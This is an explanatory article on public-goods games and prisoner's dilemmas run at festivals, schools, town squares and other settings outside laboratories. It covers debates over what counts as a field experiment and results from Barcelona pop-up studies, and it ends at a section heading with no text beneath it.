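# Public-goods games outside laboratories and online panels

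## The public-goods game and what it means to leave the laboratory

A public-goods game is an experiment on cooperation in which each member of a small group receives some money and divides it between a private account and a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and shares it equally among all members, including those who put in nothing. Each member earns the most by putting in nothing, even though the group earns the most if everyone puts in everything. Economists and psychologists use the game to study how people come to contribute to things that everyone can use whether or not they have contributed, such as clean air or a village irrigation channel.

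Most players are students at computers in a university laboratory, or workers on online panels such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people take part in studies over the internet for pay. Fewer studies take the game to festivals, museums, villages and firms, or build the same conflict of interest into an ordinary activity such as fishing. Economists disagree about which of these studies count as field experiments. The disagreement is partly about terminology, but changing the place, the people or the task can alter the results, and the label "field experiment" doesn't show which of these changed.

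### The dilemma in numbers

The game is one kind of social dilemma: a situation in which each person does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, yet all do better if all cooperate. Experimenters mostly use a linear version, in which every token in the pot earns the same return. CORE Econ's *Public goods game*, a classroom version of the standard design, has groups of four who stay together for ten rounds. Each player receives 20 tokens a round and decides in private how many to contribute. The players do not know who the others in their group are and may not talk. After each round they see the group's total contribution and their own income. The pot produces 1.6 tokens for each token in it, and each of the four players gets a quarter of that, or 0.4. So, for any player in any round:

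income = 20 − own contribution + 0.4 × total contributions of the group

In general terms, with an endowment E, a contribution cᵢ by player i, a multiplier m and N players:

income of player i = E − cᵢ + (m / N) × (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N)

The marginal per-capita return, m / N, is the amount a player gets back from the pot for each unit they put in.

If all four players keep their tokens, each has 20. If all four give everything, the pot of 80 grows to 128 and each has 32. If one player free-rides, taking a share of the pot while contributing nothing, the pot of 60 grows to 96 and everyone receives 24. The three givers end with those 24 tokens, while the free-rider, who also kept 20, has 44. Compared with everyone giving, the free-rider gains 12 tokens, the others each lose 8, and the group's total falls from 128 to 116. A single giver among three free-riders does even worse, ending with 8 tokens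 while the others have 28.

A player who moves one token to the pot gets back 0.4, a loss of 0.6. The other three players gain 0.4 each, or 1.2 together. The contributor's loss is the same whatever the others do, so a player who cares only about their own income gives nothing.

For this to hold, the multiplier must be above 1 and below the number of players. If it is under 1, the group loses money on every contribution and nobody should give. If it is above 4 in a group of four, each token returns more to its owner than it cost, so giving is profitable. *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025), a study of public-goods games in 134 Honduran villages, states the same two conditions for its groups of five: a contributed unit must be worth more to the group than it costs, and the giver's one-fifth share must be worth less than that cost. The temptation to keep one's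 tokens also depends on group size, even when the multiplier is the same. With a multiplier of 1.6, increasing the group from four people to eight lowers the return per token from 0.4 to 0.2, so giving costs each player more.

Playing ten rounds does not change the prediction for players who care only about money and expect the same of everyone else. In the last round, their choices cannot affect later play, so they all keep their tokens. Choices in round nine therefore cannot change what happens in round ten, so they keep their tokens in round nine too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

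### What students do in the laboratory

Students start by contributing a substantial part of their endowment, but not all of it, and contribute less as the rounds go by. Both findings date back to experiments in the 1980s, according to the literature review in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), a paper about language models. The review also describes attempts to sustain cooperation by letting players give rewards or pay to punish one another.

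Much of the explanation rests on conditional cooperation, which means contributing more when others contribute more or are expected to. Researchers can detect it by asking each player in advance how much they would contribute for each average contribution by the others, from 0 to 20 tokens. They pay some players according to these schedules, so that a careless answer costs money.

Conditional cooperation can produce the decline even if nobody's taste for cooperation changes. Suppose three players start at 10 tokens and afterwards match the group's average in the previous round, while the fourth always gives nothing. The average in round one is 7.5, so the three give 7.5 in round two. The average then falls to about 5.6, so they give that in round three. By round ten each of them is giving less than one token. Some players instead match the others up to a point but give less again once the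 others give a lot. *Partial exploiters sustain cooperation* (2026) reports that this "hump-shaped" strategy can coexist stably with unconditional cooperation.

Learning is an alternative explanation for the decline. If some players do not see at first that they earn more by keeping their money, and work this out over several rounds, their contributions fall in much the same way. Contribution records alone do not distinguish the two explanations. Passers-by often have time for only one round, which avoids the problem only because it gives a starting level and no decline.

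The prediction that people give nothing assumes they value only money. They may give because they also value other things, which the experimenter does not control. The model in the Honduran study includes an altruism term, d × c^α, where c is the contribution, d is the strength of the motive in that person and α lies between 0 and 1. Because α is below 1, each further unit given adds less satisfaction than the one before. If this is the only motive besides money, a player gives until the satisfaction from one more lempira (the Honduran currency) no longer makes up for the money lost on it, and so may give some and keep the rest. A sufficiently altruistic person then hardly faces a dilemma.

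### The prisoner's dilemma, common pools and collective risk

The prisoner's dilemma is the smallest case of the same conflict, with two players who each have two options. The public-goods formula produces one if two players start with 20 tokens each, the multiplier stays at 1.6, and each player must contribute all or nothing. If both give, they have 32 each, and if both keep, they have 20 each. If only one gives, the giver has 16 and the other has 36. Unlike in the larger game, a player cannot give just some of the tokens, or hide among several others when contributions fall short.

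In a common-pool game, players decide how much to take from a shared stock, such as fish in a lake, and cooperating means taking less. The fish one player takes are gone for the others, whereas in the public-goods game one player's share of the pot does not reduce anyone else's. People may also feel differently about taking than about failing to give, even when the payoffs are the same, so a result from one game may not hold in the other.

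The collective-risk game, often used to represent climate negotiations, adds a target. Players contribute to a common fund, and if it falls short, the group will probably lose whatever its members have kept. Suppose the risk of loss is 90 per cent, the group is two tokens short, and a player who still holds 20 has the last move. Adding two tokens leaves the player 18 for certain, while holding back leaves 20 with a one-in-ten chance, or 2 on average, so a selfish player would contribute. Once the fund has reached its target, or can no longer reach it, any further token is wasted. A player's best choice therefore depends on what the others do, and the game fits the strict definition of a social dilemma only loosely. A group may miss the target because its members were selfish or because they misjudged one another.

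### Six features that can change

In 2004 the economists Glenn Harrison and John List proposed a way to describe how far an experiment has moved from the laboratory. They named six features of an experiment and asked whether each comes from the world or from the experimenter, rather than treating field experiments as laboratory experiments with looser controls. Collins explains the six features in plain terms in *Types of experiments*, and each has an obvious counterpart in a public-goods game.

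- The subject pool. The players may be students, a broader public, or the very people the question is about.
- The information that players bring to the task. Someone who has sat on a village water committee has met this problem before.
- The commodity. The pot may hold abstract tokens or an actual good, for example a contribution to repairing a well.
- The task, or the rules of trading. Typing a number from 0 to 20 is not how people usually cooperate.
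- The stakes. They may be the small change of a student session or something comparable to what people stand to gain and lose in life.
- The environment. The surroundings in which a decision naturally arises can suggest a role to play or a rule of thumb to follow.

These features can change separately, and some can change within a laboratory. In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) changed only the task. Players in groups of five steered figures around a small virtual world with an orchard and a river. Apples earned rewards, but they grew more slowly as the river filled with pollution, and a player cleaning the river could not pick apples at the same time. Contributing took time and some skill. Groups succeeded when players could identify one another and track reputations, and failed when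 everyone was anonymous. This is still a laboratory experiment by the usual standards, but contributing looks much more like work than entering a number on a screen does.

The information that players bring with them is harder to see and probably harder to control. List (2026), in *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments*, points out that people have faced situations like the public-goods game all their lives, nearly always with others they would meet again. They may therefore play a single round among strangers as if they would meet again, and the experimenter then mistakes a habit of protecting their reputation for generosity. Others, including the economist Ernst Fehr and the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, reject this reading and take the generosity as genuine. Surroundings can also affect how people play, and even the game's name can make a difference. List cites experiments in which calling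 a prisoner's dilemma the "Wall Street Game" instead of the "Community Game" halved cooperation, although the payoffs were identical. Setting up a table at a charity fair in effect frames the game too.

Harrison and List sorted experiments into four types. A conventional laboratory experiment uses students, abstract goods and imposed rules. An artefactual field experiment is the same except that the participants are not students. A framed field experiment adds a real good, task or setting, and participants still know that researchers are studying them. In a natural field experiment, people go about an ordinary activity without knowing that they are being studied. Collins describes the scheme as more a spectrum than a precise taxonomy, which seems right because its six features each vary by degrees.

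List's later paper makes the boxes sharper by reducing them to three questions. Are the participants the people the research is about? Do they act in their natural environment? Do they know that someone is studying them? List then writes the difference between an effect measured in the laboratory and the effect in the natural setting as a sum:

laboratory effect − natural effect = ΔS + ΔE + ΔA + ΔP

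An "effect" here is the difference made by a treatment such as showing players one another's contributions. ΔS is the part of the gap that comes from studying a different group of people, ΔE the part from an artificial environment, and ΔA the part from awareness of being watched. ΔP comes from participation, since people who agree to join a study may differ from those who decline. An artefactual experiment removes ΔS, and a framed one also removes ΔE. A natural field experiment removes ΔA and ΔP as well, because people can't decline a study they don't know about.

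The formula does not predict how large the four terms will be or whether they will have the same sign, and two large errors can cancel. It also applies to only one population in one setting. List says explicitly that an effect found among one firm's customers in one city need not hold in another city some years later. Finally, the formula concerns treatment effects, whereas many games outside the laboratory report a level, such as the average amount people gave. The same four influences affect a level, but there is no control group to help subtract them out.

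### Do new people or a new place make a field experiment?

Harrison and List could not agree on whether the mildest of their types, a laboratory game with unusual subjects, was a field experiment at all. Levitt and List (2008) report in a footnote in *Field Experiments in Economics* that, after considerable debate, the two adopted the word "artefactual" as a compromise.

Gneezy and Imas argue in *Lab in the Field* that neither the location nor the population is enough to make a study a field experiment. They discuss a Danish study in which researchers ran a standard laboratory experiment in hotels to reach a representative sample of the country's population. Harrison and List classify this as an artefactual field experiment, but Gneezy and Imas regard the hotel as a laboratory that happens to be off campus. In their second case, a team brought a representative sample into its own laboratory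 for an experiment on social preferences. Under Harrison and List's scheme this is also an artefactual field experiment, even though it took place at the university, while Gneezy and Imas call it a laboratory experiment.

They reserve the term "lab-in-the-field" for a study that uses a standard, validated laboratory game, takes place in a naturalistic environment, and draws its participants from the population that the theory is about. One of their examples is a team-production game with the payoffs of a public-goods game, which Gary Charness and Marie Claire Villeval ran with junior and senior employees at two large French firms. Because the game was standard, Charness and Villeval could repeat it with students and retirees in an ordinary laboratory, where they found the same pattern. The strongest practical argument for using an unaltered game in the field is that if the results differ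 from those in the laboratory, the difference can't be due to the rules.

Charness, Gneezy and Kuhn (2013), in *Experimental methods*, proposed a third category beside laboratory and field, the "extra-laboratory experiment". It covers studies in the same spirit as laboratory experiments that researchers conduct in a non-standard way. The advantage is that researchers who use the term are open about how little may have changed from the laboratory. The drawback is that the category is defined mostly by what it is not, so it could include games played over the internet, in a hotel or in a remote village.

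List disagrees with Gneezy and Imas and considers "lab-in-the-field" too broad, because researchers use it both for token games with farmers and for studies in which farmers make real planting decisions on real land. The same farmers might take part in both, but ΔE disappears in the planting study. List would let researchers keep the label but asks them to add the type of experiment: "lab-in-the-field: AFE" for an artefactual field experiment and "lab-in-the-field: FFE" for a framed one.

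Both sides agree that testing the relevant people is worthwhile, and neither claims that moving laptops to a new building makes the results more realistic. They disagree about whether testing those people is enough to call a study a "field" study. Readers of public-goods experiments are safer ignoring the label and checking which of the six features changed.

### One game in four settings

The four-player game with 20 tokens could be run with students in a hotel conference room, at a stall at a fair, or on tablets in a village. A fourth case builds the same conflict of interest into a day's fishing for anglers who do not know they are being observed. The schemes classify these four cases as follows.

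| Setting | What has changed | Harrison and List's types | The rival view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students in a hotel | The room | Laboratory experiment | Laboratory or extra-laboratory experiment |
| Visitors at a fair | The people and the surroundings | Artefactual field experiment, though List's later definition leaves room for doubt | Extra-laboratory experiment; lab-in-the-field only if the visitors are the population of interest |
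| Villagers on tablets | The people, what they know, and the surroundings | Artefactual field experiment | Lab-in-the-field, if the question is about such villages |
| Anglers who are unaware | All six features, and awareness | Natural field experiment | Field experiment |

A public-goods game played in a hotel conference room is easy to classify as a laboratory experiment. The participants are still students allocating tokens, and a conference room is no more natural a setting for that decision than a computer room.

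Researchers call a temporary public set-up like the one at the fair a pop-up experiment, and they call recruiting whoever is present and willing opportunistic sampling. Whether the game at the fair counts as an artefactual field experiment depends on which version of the scheme one applies. The 2004 wording requires only a non-standard subject pool, and a crowd of families and pensioners qualifies. In the 2026 paper, however, List requires that the participants come from the population the research is about. The crowd meets this requirement if the research is about how visitors to this fair treat a shared picnic ground. If the research is about people in general, the crowd is a convenience sample, older and more mixed than a class of students but still made up of people who like fairs and had ten minutes to spare. The task also remains artificial, because a fair is not a natural environment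 for dividing tokens.

List applies the same reasoning to online panels. In List's terms, a token game on Prolific or Mechanical Turk is a laboratory experiment with a different convenience pool, even though the participants sit at home. It also has added problems, such as workers with several accounts and answers written by bots or language models. Matching the sample to the census by age and education corrects for those traits, but not for whatever made these particular people sign up.

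The Honduran study comes closer to what Gneezy and Imas have in mind. Villagers played ten rounds in fixed groups of five, and each could contribute up to 12 lempiras a round. They followed the rules of a laboratory game, but their cooperation matters to anyone interested in village life. Harrison and List's scheme and the rival one differ here only in what they call the study. To turn it into a framed field experiment, the researchers would have to change the good or the task, for instance by letting the villagers put money or labour into a real local project. The choice would then be closer to life, but the researchers would lose the payoff formula, because nobody could say in advance what a metre of repaired path is worth to each household.

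The anglers see no formula at all. An experimenter cannot hand people 20 tokens and a sheet of rules without revealing the study, so the dilemma has to be part of the fishing itself, as in the experiments that economists have set up at a fishing pond. The owner of a stocked pond might, for example, release extra fish for everyone later in the day if the group as a whole catches few in the morning. The researcher must also control who faces which rule, say by drawing lots for the days on which the owner offers the bonus, or the study is observational rather than experimental. Studying people without their consent also needs a justification. United States rules allow an ethics board to waive consent when the risk is minimal, the waiver does not harm the participants' rights or welfare, and the research would be impossible without it. List argues that natural field experiments generally meet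 these conditions.

All the schemes classify the pond as the field, but a single choice is also hardest to interpret there. A student who contributes nothing in the standard game has taken the action that earns the most money, because the experimenter fixed the payoffs. An angler who goes on fishing all morning may be free-riding on the others' restraint, may not believe in the bonus, or may enjoy fishing more than having fish. The anglers can also watch and copy one another and talk from one day to the next, so a rule meant for Tuesday's group can affect Wednesday's. List describes research in such a setting as a joint test of the theory of behaviour and the assumptions about what people want and know, so if a prediction fails, the catch alone does not show which of them was wrong.

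## Experiments at festivals, fairs and in public squares

Since 2012, the physicist Josep Perelló of the University of Barcelona and a changing group of colleagues have run experiments on human behaviour at fairs, at festivals and in town squares. They call these pop-up experiments, after the shops and restaurants that open for a few days where a crowd is likely. *Citizen Science practices for Computational Social Sciences research* (Sagarra, Gutiérrez-Roig and colleagues, 2015) describes a light, movable set-up in which volunteers know they are taking part in research and are later told the results. To reach a broader mix of people than the usual students, the researchers went where people already were instead of inviting them to a laboratory.

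Their first seven experiments drew 1,255 volunteers and cost between 1,000 and 4,000 euros per experiment, about 2,200 on average. Three of the seven concerned cooperation, and these had 761 of the volunteers.

| Experiment | Date | What people did | Volunteers | Approximate budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bee-Path 1 | June 2012 | Walked round a science fair while their phones tracked them | 101 | €4,000 |
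| Cooperation 1 | December 2012 | Played a repeated prisoner's dilemma at a games festival | 168 | €2,000 |
| Bee-Path 2 | June 2013 | Searched a park for hidden mannequins | 68 | €3,500 |
| Mr. Banks 1 | December 2013 | Guessed whether a share market would rise or fall | 283 | €2,500 |
| Cooperation 2 | March 2014 | Played the same prisoner's dilemma in a school | 52 | €1,000 |
| Dr. Brain | December 2014 | Played many different two-person games at a games festival | 541 | €1,000 |
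| Mr. Banks 2 | July 2015 | Guessed the share market again, at a conference | 42 | €1,300 |

The listed budgets leave out some costs. In December 2012 the 168 players earned an average of 15.12 euros each, or about 2,540 euros in total, more than the 2,000 euros listed. Up to ten researchers and helpers worked on Dr. Brain for a weekend, and the 1,000 euros listed can hardly have covered their wages.

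An event lasts a day or two, so researchers get only one attempt. The second Bee-Path experiment failed because the stand was far from the entrance, the phones tracked people's locations inaccurately, and vandals moved or stole the mannequins.

### How a pop-up experiment runs

The researchers first need an agreement with an event's organisers. Barcelona's city council offered them places at a science fair and at DAU, the city's board-games festival. The organisers gain an activity for their programme, and the researchers fit the game into the space and hours available. For the 2012 game, they had an isolated 20-square-metre room that held twelve players at a time. Two years later, the Dr. Brain experiment had 60 square metres on the path from the main entrance and took up to 25 players at a time.

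Recruiting starts before the event, with a press release and an entry in the official programme, and continues on the spot. For Dr. Brain, the team put up scenery, handed out flyers and hired an actor to play the title character. In 2012 they told visitors only that this was a "social experiment", and often had to work hard to persuade them to take part. Gutiérrez-Roig, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2014), in *Transition from reciprocal cooperation to persistent behaviour in social dilemmas*, argue that this approach reduced self-selection because the players had not volunteered unprompted. The reduction can only have been partial, since everyone there had chosen to visit a games festival and could still say no.

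All players sign a consent form, and the researchers keep names separate from decisions. At the 2012 festival, minors went in alone while their guardians waited outside, then collected their money in front of their guardians. When the researchers ran the same game at a school, they informed the parents beforehand and obtained their explicit permission. This gave parents more time to decide than the few minutes a family has at a festival stall.

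In Dr. Brain, each player learned the rules from a tablet tutorial with two example rounds and could ask the staff questions until play began. Players read that they should not talk, that there were no wrong answers, and that more points meant a better chance of a prize. The two actions appeared as randomly chosen colours, so players did not see the words "cooperate" and "defect" (the usual term for not cooperating). Some framing remained, because the experiment had a cartoon character and looked like entertainment, and the English translation of the tutorial mostly calls the other player an "opponent".

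Forming groups is harder at a fair than in a laboratory, where researchers can invite the right number of people for a fixed time. The 2012 game needed four people from the same age band at once, and few visitors over 65 were willing to play. Dr. Brain needed only pairs, and the software re-paired the 15 to 25 people in the room every round. An operator started the session once everyone had pressed a button to show they were ready, and each round had a 40-second limit. If someone failed to answer, or the number of players was odd, the software chose for the missing person. The researchers excluded those 143 choices from the analysis, although the partners in those pairs had already seen the results.

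Payment varies a good deal. The 2012 players received cash, including 5 euros for turning up. In Dr. Brain, every 40 points earned a ticket in a lottery for four shopping vouchers worth 50 euros each. The prizes averaged 37 cents for each of the 541 players, and a choice that brought five more points gave a player one eighth of the points needed for another ticket.

The reward need not be money. Behavioral Scientist's *The Lemonade Ultimatum* describes an ultimatum game at Burning Man, a festival in the Nevada desert, in which one person proposes a split and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. The two researchers used cold lemonade instead of cash because of the festival's principles. Conditions were harsh, so they tested just one offer, a tenth of the lemonade. With a single offer, the natural comparison is with earlier studies that used money, but a thirsty person in a desert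 may value a sip of lemonade differently from a few coins.

Finally, the researchers report back to participants. Visitors can talk to them on the spot, and after Dr. Brain each player received a personal report by email. Talks and published papers follow months later. Screens with live results help draw a crowd but could influence people who have yet to play, so the team tried to show only information that would not affect the question under study. Sagarra and colleagues admit that in some experiments they disappointed volunteers at some stage because they had underestimated the work.

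### Dr. Brain and the five types of player

A player may defect in a prisoner's dilemma for the extra gain from exploiting a cooperator or for fear of being exploited, and a single game does not show which. In *Humans display a reduced set of consistent behavioral phenotypes in dyadic games*, Poncela-Casasnovas, Gutiérrez-Roig and colleagues (2016) separated these motives by changing the payoffs from one round to the next.

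Two players who both cooperated always received 10 points each, and two who both defected received 5 each. If only one cooperated, the defector received T points and the cooperator S points. T could be any whole number from 5 to 15 and S any whole number from 0 to 10, giving an 11 × 11 grid of 121 combinations. When T is above 10, a player gains by defecting against a cooperator. When S is below 5, a player who cooperates with a defector earns less than by defecting too. Each of the four combinations of these conditions corresponds to a well-known game.

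| Game | T (lone defector) | S (lone cooperator) | Obstacle to cooperation | Share of cooperative choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Above 10 | Below 5 | Temptation and risk | 29% |
| Snowdrift | Above 10 | Above 5 | Temptation | 40% |
| Stag hunt | Below 10 | Below 5 | Risk | 46% |
| Harmony | Below 10 | Above 5 | None | 80% |

Each of the four games covers 25 combinations on the grid, and the remaining 21 lie on the borders between games. Players each completed 13 to 18 rounds, with randomly drawn payoffs and a new partner each time. They made 8,366 choices in total, about 69 for each combination.

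Most surprisingly, players defected a fifth of the time in the harmony game, where cooperating earns more points whatever the other person does. Neither greed for points nor fear of losing them can explain this, so those players either misunderstood the game or cared about something other than their own score.

To look for types of player, the researchers described each person by their share of cooperative choices in each of the four games. They then used the k-means algorithm to sort people into groups whose members were as similar as possible. Five groups scored best on a standard measure of how compact and distinct the groups are.

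- Envious players (30 per cent) cooperated only in those harmony games where S was at least as large as T. In a game with T = 8 and S = 6 they defected, although this cost them points, because a lone cooperator would finish behind the other player.
- Pessimists (21 per cent) picked the action with the better worst case. They cooperated in harmony and snowdrift, where a lone cooperator still gets more than 5.
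- Optimists (20 per cent) picked the action with the highest possible payoff. They cooperated in harmony and the stag hunt, where nothing beats the 10 points from joint cooperation.
- Trustful players (17 per cent) cooperated almost everywhere.
- Undefined players (12 per cent) cooperated about half the time in every game, with no pattern that the researchers could interpret.

The envious, the pessimists and the optimists all defect in the prisoner's dilemma, each for a different reason. An experimenter who used only that game would see 71 per cent of the crowd behave the same way. The types are simplifications, however. If everyone followed the rule for their type exactly, the cooperation rate would be 23 per cent (17 from the trustful and 6 from the undefined), but the observed rate was 29 per cent.

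The grouping is fairly robust. Five groups remained the best solution even after the researchers removed up to 55 per cent of the players at random, and no clear groups appeared when they scrambled the choices across people. Each individual's label is much less certain, because each person made only about 15 choices over four games, or three or four per game. The group names also describe motives that the experiment did not measure. Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues suggest that the "envious" may have wanted status or lacked trust. Many people may simply have wanted to win, since they were playing for 37 cents against an "opponent" across the room at a games festival.

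### Who paid in the climate game

A year later the researchers returned to the festival with a collective-risk game and much higher stakes. In *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, Vicens, Bueno-Guerra and colleagues (2018) divided 324 participants aged 11 to 73 into 54 groups of six. Each group had ten rounds to collect 120 euros for a climate fund, and each person could contribute at most 4 euros per round. If the group succeeded, its members kept the rest of their money as a gift card, and the fund paid for planting trees. If the group failed, they had a one-in-ten chance of keeping what they had left.

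In about half of the groups, each player started with 40 euros. In the others, the software randomly assigned starting amounts of 20, 30, 40, 40, 50 and 60 euros, so every group had 240 euros in total. Players could see how much each of the others had contributed.

Every group reached the target, whether or not its members had started equal. Only about half the groups had done so when Manfred Milinski and colleagues ran the original version of the game with the same target and risk. The festival groups paid in more than the necessary 12 euros a round from the start and slowed down near the end, whereas the original groups fell behind and had to catch up.

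In the unequal groups, players who started with 60 euros gave the most, about 28 euros, compared with 14 from those who started with 20. But the richest gave a smaller share of their money than the poorest, 47 per cent against 71 per cent. The limit of 4 euros a round explains little of this difference, because the richest could have given up to two thirds of their money and stayed well below that.

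Vicens and colleagues consider three standards of fairness. If everyone should pay the same 20 euros, the rich paid too much and the poor too little. If everyone should pay half of what they have, the rich paid too little and the poor too much. If everyone should end with the same 20 euros, the richest should have paid 40 and the poorest nothing, which makes the treatment of the poor look even worse. The researchers choose the second, proportional standard because it leaves the initial inequality unchanged.

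The gains from success lead to the same conclusion as the proportional standard. In a group that failed, a player who started with 20 euros and gave nothing would keep 2 on average, and one who started with 60 would keep 6. After the successful games, the poorest players had about 6 euros left and the richest about 32. Cooperation therefore earned the poorest roughly 4 euros and the richest roughly 26. It also raised the ratio between what the richest and poorest kept from three to one to more than five to one.

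Two thirds of the participants agreed that people with more money should contribute more. But among the rich players, who had 60 euros each, those who firmly supported proportional contributions gave less than the others, 2.60 euros a round compared with 3.05. Each unequal group had only one rich player, so this comparison rests on fewer than thirty people.

The reason every group succeeded is less clear. The game took place in the week after the Paris climate summit, but the researchers rule out knowledge as the reason because 91 per cent failed a short quiz on subjects such as the greenhouse effect and the Kyoto Protocol. The quiz did not measure concern, though, and people can care about the climate without knowing what the Kyoto Protocol says. The trees may also have helped, although Milinski's groups had a climate cause too, a newspaper advertisement. Because no group failed, the experiment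 can't show whether inequality makes failure more likely, only how successful groups split the contributions.

### Eye contact in the square at Tàrrega

In September 2017 Cigarini, Vicens and Perelló set up a prisoner's dilemma in the main square of Tàrrega, a Catalan town of 16,000 people whose street-arts festival attracts more than 100,000 visitors. The experiment was part of the festival's opening show, and the researchers had held workshops with residents to find out what concerned them. The experiment tested whether people treat a partner differently according to gender once they have seen each other (*Gender-based pairings influence cooperative expectations and behaviours*, 2020).

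Two stations stood at different entrances to the square, almost 100 metres apart. At each one, two players with a tablet each stood on opposite sides of a movable wall while passers-by watched. At one station, the players didn't know who was behind the wall. At the other, they first looked into each other's eyes for 30 seconds. All players said what they expected their partner to do, then made a single choice. Points improved their chances in lotteries for five pairs of festival tickets worth 30 euros a pair. The chance of winning was worth at most about a third of a euro per player.

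The station without eye contact had 374 players and the station with eye contact had 290, including 200 people who played at both. Players cooperated 84 per cent of the time at each station. Among those who played at both, eye contact made no significant difference. The researchers did not assign people to stations at random, but players did not know in advance which station involved eye contact.

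Differences appeared only when the researchers split the players who had eye contact by the gender of each pair. Men cooperated 76 per cent of the time with other men and 92 per cent with women. Women cooperated 84 per cent of the time with men and 83 per cent with other women. Men paired with men were also the least likely to expect cooperation, with 72 per cent predicting it, compared with 92 per cent of women paired with men.

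Cigarini and colleagues describe the difference in the men's cooperation as significant, but its p-value is 0.075, above the usual limit of 0.05. Few men defected: about 12 of the 50 facing men and about 5 of the 67 facing women. If four of the 12 had cooperated, the gap would have been about half as large. The difference in expectations has better support, with a p-value of 0.018.

Even if the men did behave differently, the reason would be unclear. The researchers suggest that men may cooperate to impress women, or may find another man's stare threatening. They did not record the partners' relationships, and some of the men and women at a festival station may have been couples or friends. Cigarini and colleagues acknowledge that asking people to predict cooperation just before they chose could also have encouraged them to cooperate. They put more weight on the differences between pairs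 than on the high overall rate of cooperation, which is sensible because everyone answered the same prediction question.

The overall cooperation rates vary too much between these events to show how cooperative the public is. People cooperated in 84 per cent of the prisoner's dilemmas at Tàrrega and in 29 per cent of those in Dr. Brain. At Tàrrega they chose once, as part of a show about local concerns, and answered a question about their "partner". In Dr. Brain they faced new payoffs and a new "opponent" every round. The crowds also differed, so nobody can say how much of the 55-percentage-point gap is due to the people and how much to the game.

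### Children at the festival and at school

At a festival in 2012, Gutiérrez-Roig and colleagues compared how people of different ages, from 10 to 87, played a prisoner's dilemma in groups of four. Most groups were drawn from a single age band, but some had players of mixed ages. Each group played 25 rounds without knowing how many there would be. In every round, each player chose one action, which applied to all three of the others.

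Over the last 15 rounds, the 24 players aged 10 to 16 cooperated 34 per cent of the time. Players aged 17 to 65 and those in mixed groups cooperated 40 to 47 per cent of the time, and players over 65 cooperated 55 per cent of the time. Cooperation appeared to increase after age 16 and again after 65.

The researchers suspected that children at a games fair might be unusually competitive, so in March 2014 they repeated the game with 53 pupils aged 12 and 13 at Jesuïtes Casp, a school in the centre of Barcelona, using the same rules and software. This time the children's cooperation rate did not differ significantly from that of the mixed groups at the festival. The combined rate for both sets of children did not differ significantly from it either.

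A difference in how the children played did reappear. Adults were more than twice as likely to cooperate after a round in which they had cooperated as after one in which they had defected. Children paid little attention to their own last choice and responded mainly to what the others had done.

Two groups can cooperate about equally often even if one switches between cooperating and defecting more frequently. Players in the mixed groups cooperated for an average of 2.9 rounds in a row and then defected for 3.2, so they cooperated in about 2.9 / (2.9 + 3.2), or 48 per cent, of all rounds. The school pupils switched much more often, with average runs of 1.7 and 2.0 rounds, but cooperated in almost the same share of rounds, 46 per cent. The children at the festival had average runs of 1.5 and 2.5 rounds, so they cooperated in about 38 per cent of rounds.

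Gutiérrez-Roig and colleagues suggest that the gap between the two sets of children may arise because children mostly copy what they see. A few defections in the first rounds would then spread through the group and keep cooperation low, and the same children might have cooperated more if fewer had defected early on. This explanation is plausible. It also means that the 24 children at the festival provide less evidence than their 600 decisions suggest, because they formed only six groups and early choices in each group could affect later ones.

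The school experiment differed from the festival one in more than location. The pupils were classmates, although they did not know which of them they were playing with, and their ages covered two years instead of seven. Teachers were in the room, and the pupils received book vouchers some weeks later instead of cash on the day. If the school result had confirmed the low rate despite these differences, it would have been strong evidence. It did not, so the comparison alone cannot show whether the festival result was due to chance, to the kind of children who attend, or to the setting.

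In Dr. Brain, a later game at the same festival, Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues found no significant difference in overall cooperation between players aged 15 or under and older players. In the climate game, also played there later, minors contributed about as much as adults. If games festivals attracted unusually uncooperative children, the difference would probably have appeared in these games too. The games were not the same, but chance in a sample of six groups now seems the most likely explanation for the earlier result.

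### Software for running such games

The 2012 game ran on adapted laboratory software. *Citizen Social Lab* (Vicens, Perelló and Duch, 2018) describes the open-source platform the group built for later experiments. A laptop acts as the server and up to 30 tablets connect to it over a local network, so the game can run without an internet connection. Researchers assemble an experiment from ready-made parts: an introduction with the privacy terms, questionnaires, a tutorial, one or more games, and a page of results for the player. A control page lets them follow every group as it plays.

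Besides the two-person games and the collective-risk game, the platform offers a trust game and a dictator game. In the trust game, one player sends money that is multiplied before it reaches the other, who decides how much to return. In the dictator game, one player decides how to divide a sum with another. Researchers can change the payoffs or add their own games. By 2018, researchers had used the platform in 15 experiments with 2,821 people, who had made about 45,200 valid decisions. In a survey after three of the games, 83 per cent of 1,178 players were satisfied or very satisfied, which matters to researchers who need festivals to invite them back.

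The set-up fits into a few bags, so repeating an experiment elsewhere is fairly easy. The group ran one study of mental-health care at community events in four Catalan towns (Lleida, Girona, Sabadell and Valls). It included a prisoner's dilemma, a trust game and a collective-risk game. This study is closer to the strict meaning of "lab-in-the-field" than Dr. Brain was, because its research question was about the people who took part, who included carers and professionals.

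Vicens, Perelló and Duch found no significant difference between the towns in cooperation, expected cooperation, trust or reciprocity, and take this as a sign that the results are robust. But the test could have missed sizeable differences, because only 42 people played in Valls and 48 in Sabadell. With 42 players, a cooperation rate is uncertain by up to 15 percentage points in either direction.

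Newer software makes exact repetition easier still, at least online. *The Morality Game* (Stanley, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a web platform on which researchers can set up multiplayer experiments without programming. They choose or generate a game tree, a diagram whose points are situations and whose branches are choices or chance events, and then set the number of rounds, group size, time limits and payoffs. They can test the design with artificial players that differ in selfishness, caution and depth of reasoning before people take part. The platform pays participants automatically through PayPal, and a "replicate" button copies all the settings of an earlier study.

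The Morality Game works with touch controls and would run on a tablet, but it is not made for passers-by. Participants have to create an account with an email address and password and then learn to read game trees, which could take most of the ten minutes a fair visitor has to spare. The game's copy button also reproduces only what happens on the screen, so researchers who want to repeat a festival experiment still need a record of where the stall stood, how the staff approached people, who refused, and what the actor at the entrance told visitors.

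## Museum kiosks, magazine contests, television and online games

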